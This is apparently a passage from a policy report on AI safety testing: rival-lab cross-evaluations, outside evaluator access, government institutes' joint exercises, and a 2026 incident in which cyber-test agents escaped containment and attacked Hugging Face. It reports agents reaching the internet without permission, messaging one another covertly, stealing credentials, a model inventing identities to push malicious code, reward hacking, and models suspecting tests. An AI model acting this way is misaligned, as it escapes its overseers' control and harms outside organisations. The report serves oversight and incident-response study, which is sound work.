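Other tests probably favoured the other company's models. OpenAI's testers had found many of their attacks by probing OpenAI's own models, then replayed them against Claude. An attack that exploits one model's weaknesses will often fail on another. Anthropic likewise built its blackmail scenarios around problems it already knew Claude had. Nobody measured these biases, so readers can't correct the scores for them. Each company could reduce the bias next time by spending a few days devising new attacks on the other's models.

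Models from both companies also sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, and a better grader would not solve that problem.

### What the companies changed

Neither company has named a specific model change it made because of the exercise. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it launched in early August, but also said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched what it was already working on. Most of those improvements probably came from earlier work, since the launch was only about a month after the tests ended. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 resisted misuse better than Opus 4 and was somewhat less sycophantic. It also said it had changed its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Anthropic described these as progress since the exercise but did not say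 that OpenAI's findings had caused it.

OpenAI said it had re-examined some of its internal evaluations, and Anthropic said that testing a rival's models had helped it improve its tools. Neither company listed the changes. They could have done so in a one-page follow-up three months later, stating, for example, whether Anthropic had added past-tense questions to its standard tests and how often its newest model answered them.

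### Why it was fairly cheap

Neither company has published its staff hours, and their impressions of the work differ. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, while Bowman and colleagues wrote of "substantial logistical investment" and expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. The kind of test may explain the difference. Software can send 60 questions in 20 disguised versions each, 1,200 prompts in total, and grade most of the answers. Anthropic's auditing conversations could be as long as a novella, and its staff reviewed some of them by hand. Computer time was a smaller burden. The open-ended investigations took about half an hour each, so running 50 on each of six models took about 150 hours of computer time, and a laboratory can run them in parallel.

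OpenAI and Anthropic had only one relationship to manage. If six laboratories all tested one another, they would have to run 30 sets of tests, two for each of the 15 pairs.

The companies used existing tests, so they didn't have to agree on new ones, but they also lacked a common protocol like those government institutes have tried in their joint tests. For example, OpenAI usually left Claude's reasoning on, while Anthropic turned it off for its main auditing tests. Reasoning sometimes raised Claude's scores and sometimes lowered them, so readers can't simply combine the two sets of results.

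Because the companies tested only released models, neither risked showing a rival an unfinished product. But the findings came too late to affect those models' launch, and GPT-5 was already on sale when the companies published. The exercise had a fixed end, which let staff return to other work, but neither company had to test again to check whether the other had corrected any problems.

Because the findings were published, other laboratories could read them for free, but Anthropic had to remove details from conversations about weapons and drugs. The engineers repairing the models would need those details. A public report with a confidential annex for the engineers would serve both groups.

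Bowman and colleagues thought that releasing tests openly would reach more developers than arranging more exchanges between pairs of laboratories. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Any laboratory can run it without negotiating with Anthropic. But developers can train their models to pass a public test, and those that use public tests instead of an exchange don't have a rival's staff looking for new problems.

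### The attempt to repeat it

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wanted more such exercises (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Shortly after the research ended, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for breaking its rules on building competing products, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety tests. Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, hoped that OpenAI's safety researchers could keep their access.

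In 2026 the companies tried to draw up a legally binding agreement for a second round of testing. Under the proposed terms, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would again test the other's released models through the API, and neither would keep the other's data.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. In late September, Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as under way. Both relied on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose headline suggests that the companies had stopped short of a deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a claim that they abandoned the deal at the contract stage "for unknown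 reasons". The talks probably ended before the press heard of them. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement or a second exercise by early December 2026, and no other laboratory appears to have joined them.

Ehsan, who writes for investors and has no inside account of the talks, suggests liability and distillation as obstacles. Elon Musk, who proposed similar tests, said liability "would be enormous" for a company that released a model after a rival's warning. Distillation seems a weaker reason to abandon the deal, since the agreement covered only models that any customer could already query.

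The promise not to keep data would reduce the risk of copying, but it could also make the results less reliable. OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by rereading Claude's answers. If testers had to delete the answers as soon as the grader had scored them, nobody could check the scores. The companies could instead keep the answers for a fixed review period, perhaps 60 days, and then delete them.

### Standing access for outside evaluators

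In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access to AI companies' systems that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's move, Mint reported.

OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed both companies' models in March 2023 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models. The September pledges were for deeper access over longer periods.

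In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported:

- Apollo Research, which had helped OpenAI design its scheming tests in 2025, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see some unreleased models and records of earlier interventions.
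- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will work at OpenAI and analyse models while they are still training.

Depending on the assessment, evaluators may also see source code and training data and talk to the engineers responsible. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says further embedded work will follow, so it has only partly carried out its pledge.

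| | Tests by a rival in 2025 | Outside evaluators under the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Released models, through the API | Unreleased models and internal records as well |
| When a finding arrives | After release | Possibly during training |
| Who can use it at once | Both developers | The developer under evaluation |
| Conflict of interest | The tester gains if the other's model looks bad | The tester depends on the developer for access |

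Evaluators depend on the labs for access, and this has already caused difficulty. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. A company can reasonably remove a training method from a report, but if it can also remove an embarrassing result, readers will learn little from what is published.

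Outside firms can avoid this problem by testing only models that are on sale. In December, the testing company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models from many developers. Gray Swan says it funded the work itself and had editorial control. The comparison measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the test instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers can compare these figures more easily than the two sets of results from 2025, but Gray Swan can't inspect how developers trained the models.

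Evaluators who work with several laboratories could also pass on warnings that rivals would not send each other. If METR found the same monitoring failure at OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have good reason to think Google should check for it too. Its contracts would determine whether it could tell Google. A laboratory could agree in advance to let evaluators share a technical description of any failure they find at two or more companies, without naming the companies.

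## Joint testing by government AI institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic could not directly combine their results because each had used its own settings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes set up in November 2024, has studied this problem by running the same tests on the same models and comparing the scores. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

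In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its name earlier that year, when it became CAISI, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

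The Network has published three joint exercises. In each, two or three lead institutes designed the tests and ran most of them, while other members translated prompts, checked results or contributed tasks.

| Exercise | Led by | Other named participants | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | None named, though other members gave input | Co-led |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Helped analyse the cybersecurity results |
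| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Absent |

Japan AISI's notice *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten participating countries, but the report on the third exercise names nine participants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which coded every member's role in all three exercises, also found that the US missed the third. The reason is unclear, but the US had not left the Network. The testers used American software for part of that exercise, and the US hosted the Network's meeting five months later.

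### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Their experts met every week. The institutes used school maths problems (GSM8K), reading questions that the text doesn't always answer (SQuAD2.0) and a test in 14 languages (MMMLU). They knew they would learn little about the model from the first two, which were too easy, but they wanted to learn about the testing process.

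Each team wrote down its choices, such as the wording of its prompts, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 in the British one and 89.9 in the Singaporean one.

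The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. A model that runs out of space halfway through a sum never gives an answer, so it gets no credit even if its reasoning was correct. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The experts might not have found these causes by discussing only the three original percentages, because the explanation was in the logs.

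Debugging could not remove the gap between the three institutes' scores on the reading test. Singapore and Britain gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The American F1 score (which falls when an answer leaves out correct words or adds wrong ones) was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. All three scores are valid. Basic instructions are closer to what an ordinary customer types, and careful prompting gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get from a model. Testers who want to compare dangerous capabilities therefore have to agree on how much effort to put into prompting. In response, the three institutes reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

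Only the American team ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but all the worked examples were in English. At an online roundtable, members suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

The second exercise followed that suggestion. Members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The English set had 699 prompts. Members translated all or part of it into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, a third AI model graded the responses, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

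Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking, and the privacy results were worse in English than in other languages.

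The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Errors of that size could create or hide the whole difference in results between English and another language. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the grader accepted because of the warning. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and added some legal cautions. The grader accepted the response, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

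Human reviewers had difficulties too. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a response that failed the test elsewhere could be lawful in Canada.

For the cybersecurity part of the exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used a common testing tool, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review but does not give a figure.

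Agreeing on everything in advance can make faults harder to spot. The pilot exposed Singapore's length limit because two other teams had run the same test separately. If one institute runs every test, a similar fault affects every score equally and nobody notices. Australia and Japan partly checked for this by repeating the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. A convener could do the same at little expense by having a second institute rerun a tenth of the tasks without seeing the first results.

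### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The Network published the exercise when it met in Vancouver in July 2025.

For the first part, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, the request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction or the model could accidentally leak a password. Two other models graded the attempts. After feedback from the previous round, Singapore kept these grades off the reviewers' main sheet to avoid influencing them.

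*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents behaved acceptably in an average of about 46 per cent of tasks with one model and 23 per cent with the other. The two graders disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

These pass rates are hard to interpret because an agent could fail by doing harm or by being unable to do a harmless task. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. France's institute concluded that testers should report a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

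Translation also added noise. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's data, the agent would search for a name that wasn't in the data. The models seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's reviewers suspected that the models were just worse at following them, since they often failed to operate the translated tools. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. OpenAI had a similar suspicion about Claude's resistance to jailbreaks in Guarani.

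The samples were also small. Each model attempted each task only once per language, so a pass rate near 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The 3-point gap between English and Hindi could easily be chance. Even the English baseline varies within the report, with the better model passing 57 per cent of tasks in the chapter on Farsi and 60 per cent in the chapter on French.

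The cybersecurity part was closer to a controlled experiment. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They began with identical settings, then changed one at a time:

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | One model got worse at high temperatures, and the other hardly changed |
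| Limit on tokens (fragments of text), from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of attempts at each task, up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect on success, but a large increase in tokens used |

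The agents could still work without a tool because the testers had removed only the shortcut to the underlying program. An agent without its Python tool could run Python from the command line, since the programming language was still installed on the machine. On Intercode, this increased token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Seah and colleagues suggest removing the program itself next time.

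Repeated attempts mattered more than most of the settings. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. A single attempt at each task would have given a rather arbitrary list of tasks the models could solve.

Members also read the transcripts and found faults in the tests. One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the agents could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Anyone who read only the scores would have attributed all of those failures to the models, though some were not the test's fault, because a more capable agent might have found a way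 round the problem.

The report's detailed analysis shows that high temperatures hurt Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest settings. The report's summary names Model F instead, probably because somebody swapped the labels, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error.

### Why a finding about method can be the most useful result

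The swapped labels for models E and F do little harm, because the published report doesn't identify either model. That anonymity also makes the safety results nearly useless to a developer. An engineer who reads that "Model B" passed 23 per cent of tasks can't tell whether it is hers, and she couldn't fix it without the transcripts even if she knew. The second exercise named its two models but did not identify which score belonged to each.

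People who run evaluations at institutes or laboratories can act on the findings about method. They can correct the file name in a minute. Using five attempts per task instead of ten saves them 595 runs for each model they test on the two cybersecurity benchmarks. If their grader marks Japanese responses, they know to have someone who reads Japanese check a sample before publishing results.

These findings also stay useful longer than scores. Llama 3.1 405B is now a very old model, but a length limit can still cut off a new model's reasoning. Specific numbers become outdated sooner than procedures. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make good use of more tokens, so a tester who copied the 2.5 million token limit could underestimate them. They recommend first trying several limits on a comparable model, then choosing one above the point where the success rate stops rising.

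### What members did next

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network in San Diego, where members and industry representatives discussed good practice in automated evaluation. NIST, of which CAISI is part, says their preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including draft guidance on benchmarks that CAISI had just released for comment. CAISI therefore had considerable influence on the principles, even though it had stayed out of one exercise.

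Members continued the discussion in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, and the results appeared in July 2026 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The document covers tests scored by software without direct human judgement, and starts with how to define an evaluation's objectives and select suitable tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance is for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models on behalf of governments and businesses. No government appears to have made the guidance compulsory.

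Individual members have expanded on parts of it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that evaluators should report enough for others to understand, trust and use their results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) grew out of the San Diego meeting and argues for testing finished applications as well as the models inside them.

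The clearest example of one exercise leading to another test comes from Singapore and South Korea. Agents in the third exercise had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, and the two countries' institutes followed this up with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which covers five kinds of leak and 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee. Singapore also put the test data from the second exercise online for any laboratory to use. But Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole Network up to November 2026.

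The institutes have not published how much work the joint testing took. Seah and colleagues name 70 contributors. Reviewing two models' attempts at 156 tasks means reading 312 records per language. If each record takes ten minutes, which is a guess, the review takes 52 hours per language, or 468 hours for all nine, not including translation and meetings.

### Papers about testing, or decisions about models

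One objection to the joint exercises is that governments have funded papers about testing when they needed decisions about models. No developer appears to have delayed or changed a model because of a joint exercise. The Network never intended the exercises to have that effect, and it warned readers of the second one not to treat the results as evidence that a system was safe, unsafe or fit for release. Most of the models tested were also already available to download.

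The best reply is that decisions need comparable tests first. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares present AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests, and calls the Network one of the more tangible results of the international AI summits. She runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that favours this kind of cooperation. The pilot supports her argument. If a law had required a model to score at least 90 per cent on the maths test, the same model would have passed in the United States with 96.4 and failed in Singapore with 89.9. The difference came from a length limit and a fault in reading the answers.

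This reply justifies the first three exercises better than it would justify a fourth of the same kind. Tests never become perfectly comparable, so a government that waits until they are will never decide anything. Before the next exercise, members could agree on who will receive each result and what that person will do with it. For example, they could send each developer the transcripts of the tests its model failed within a week and ask for a response within a month. This would not commit any government to a common rule. National institutes could then use the improved methods in their own tests of unreleased models, where a result can still affect a launch.

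They would also need to know which members can run those tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Kenya or Canada running them in any of the three. The records don't show whether the two countries chose this arrangement, which may have been an efficient way to divide the work. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead. That would require more coordination, but a country that has only translated and annotated may struggle to repeat the test when a new model comes out. If Kenya's institute wants to test next year whether a new model will help a thief impersonate a bank, it can start from ten tasks of its own, but it would still need access to the model, computers to run the test on, and staff who have run one before.

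## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what other laboratories learned from it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. By late September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute had each disclosed that agents in cyber tests had attacked real organisations or tried to. Most of what the laboratories and the institute are known to have learned from one another came from public posts, so the case gives some idea of how much they can learn from publication without a forum.

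| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent leave messages for other agents and reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken over a shared server. OpenAI rebuilt it and told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw |
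| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published another |

### Two companies with half the evidence each

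Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. The company had used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the agents' actions, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. It informed the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour by its test agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

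This was a hidden profile, in which each company held only part of the information needed to identify the attacker. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had traces of the attack, while OpenAI had misbehaving agents and a set of stolen credentials. The two companies identified the attacker within hours of comparing specific items. They might have done so on 17 July if OpenAI had asked whether any of its own addresses appeared in the logs, though neither company has said whether Hugging Face had found the server name by then.

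Hugging Face's post also included a complaint that an AI company could act on. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran an openly downloadable model on their own machines. By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams more access to its models' cyber capabilities. This solved the problem for Hugging Face, but other defenders still had to apply.

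### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the danger before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the server takeover in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen some of that communication in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

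No forum could have made up for this, because a laboratory's representative can only pass on what colleagues have told her. OpenAI is now writing a protocol that defines which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response and who may stop a test. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

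OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This claim deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what had happened. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the people who tuned the monitors had never seen.

The outside investigation does not establish what went wrong between teams. METR and Redwood Research wrote 91 pages, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The observation in May and the alert in June came before that week, so readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about them. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

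### What OpenAI's notice set off

OpenAI's notice of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) gave only preliminary findings, but it already contained enough for another laboratory to start work. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for the company to explain more.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July for tests in which Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. It found worrying transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious one, Claude obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.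 By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

All three incidents involved tests run with Irregular, the security-testing company whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. Three other customers of Irregular then disclosed similar cases:

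| Company | Disclosure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Its own search, after OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Findings by outside testers |
| Meta | 5 August | A report in The Information |
| Google | 18 September | An enquiry from the Wall Street Journal |

Irregular described Meta's case as the same evaluation issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). In both a test of Claude and a test of an OpenAI model, the invented target company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site.

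Google's models had broken into three companies in May. Google knew by July but decided that the public did not need to know, because the models had done no harm and had stopped once they identified their targets as real (Willison, 2026). That reasoning was only about the damage, but other developers could have learned from how the models stopped. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped, while an older one had carried on after identifying its target as real, so records from both companies would have been better evidence about what makes a model stop than records from one.

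Britain's AI Security Institute had a different problem, because it gave agents internet access on purpose during tests from 25 to 28 July. In 122 attempts, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action. In the worst, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to try to persuade volunteers to accept malicious code. It failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) cautions against treating such behaviour as an escape. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, because stronger containment does not stop agents from misusing access that testers gave them deliberately.

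Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that by 7 August Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests, and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way of containing them. This change protected at least four laboratories that shared Irregular as a contractor. The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reported that Irregular was also preparing guidance on running cyber evaluations safely.

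The cost of the searches and the interruption to testing is mostly unknown. None of the companies appears to have published the staff hours it spent, and the interruption may have cost more than the searches. Anthropic searched quickly because it had kept its transcripts and knew what to look for.

### Whether a private warning came first

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which attributes the search to OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the search revealed it, so Anthropic could not have warned anyone about it before 23 July.

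Less is known about how the news reached the other customers. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) said two outside testing partners identified the incidents involving its models, so at least some of the information came through contractors rather than from a rival. Google has not said publicly how it found out.

In its account of its response, OpenAI lists JFrog, Hugging Face and other affected services among those it contacted, and does not appear to mention a private warning to another laboratory. The public record therefore contains no sign of a warning between laboratories before publication, but they could have shared one through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel without outsiders hearing of it.

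An earlier exchange would have had to deal with two separate causes. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the agents in Irregular's tests went through an open connection. A technical description of the flaw would have told Anthropic nothing about Irregular. The useful part was a question that any laboratory could put to its own records. OpenAI could have sent it on 6 July, the day it told JFrog about the flaw. An invented version might read:

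> To the heads of cyber testing at the other five laboratories: Agents in one of our sealed tests reached the internet and used a shared server to leave each other messages. We are still investigating. Please search your transcripts since April, including those from tests run by contractors, for any contact with outside systems, and tell me by Friday whether you found any.

If Anthropic had searched as quickly as it did later, it could have found its three incidents by 8 July, and Irregular could have closed the connection more than two weeks sooner. That would still have been too late to prevent the breaches at Google in May or Anthropic's earliest case in April. Anthropic also might not have stopped its tests because of a private message about a server problem. By 23 July it had a much stronger reason to stop them, because a real company had been breached.

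A warning from Anthropic or Google in the spring could have done more, but neither had noticed its own breaches. The problem at that point was detecting breaches, so a monthly call would have produced six honest reports that nothing had happened.

Anthropic had identified the incident involving Mythos 5 by 24 July. The British institute began its tests the next day, and the worst case in those tests involved the same model. Anthropic's account does not mention warning the institute before the tests began. A warning might have changed nothing, because the institute had chosen to allow internet access and OpenAI's notice was already public. Even so, a tester about to run the same model is an obvious one to warn, and a list of who is testing which model would have shown Anthropic whom to contact.

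### Why reporting laws did not fill the gap

Several jurisdictions already require developers to report serious incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the research organisation GovAI published on 18 September, explains why these rules contributed little. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. If OpenAI had told only the EU, Anthropic might never have searched its transcripts.

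GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations to policymakers. The right-hand column applies each of them to the events of 2026:

| Recommendation | How it bears on this case |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Could cover the server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test |
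| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could look beyond the one week that OpenAI chose |
| Require more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found its incidents in stored transcripts |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | Lawyers would have less reason to delay a warning |
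| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | Other laboratories would not depend on a company's decision to publish |

In May, before the breach, the Frontier Model Forum argued for keeping reports of near misses voluntary so that companies would stay candid with each other. It also warned that broad reporting duties could make serious cases hard to find among reports of little value.

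The two positions conflict mainly over near misses. GovAI proposes safe harbours because it also wants candour, and the Forum called for clearer protections for companies that share. An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, combined both aims. It suggested protecting developers from liability arising from taking part. Alternatively, in a voluntary scheme, each developer could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments for participating in good faith. A company that withheld information could then lose money, but only if someone detected the omission.

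The events of 2026 partly support each side. Two of Irregular's four customers published before the press had their story, and two published afterwards. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents on its sites after searching for them. So when companies were left to decide what to publish, others had to uncover several cases. But the Forum was defending confidential sharing, and a company that keeps an event from the public may still have told its peers. The Forum could strengthen its argument by stating how many of these cases its members had heard about before the public did.

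The definition of "near miss" also affects how much laboratories would have to report under a wider duty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts every near miss as an incident, and almost any agent that tries to get around the restrictions of its test environment might qualify. A narrower duty could apply whenever an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, even if it does no damage or is being tested at the time. That would cover the Hugging Face breach and the cases at Irregular, and an authority would receive few enough reports to read them all. It would not cover OpenAI's trouble in May and June, at least until an agent used somebody else's account, so laboratories would still need a voluntary channel for reporting early signs of a problem.

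### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced its own rules for publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how the process works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Time limit for publication |
|---|---|
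| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve other organisations | Longer, with no fixed number of days given |

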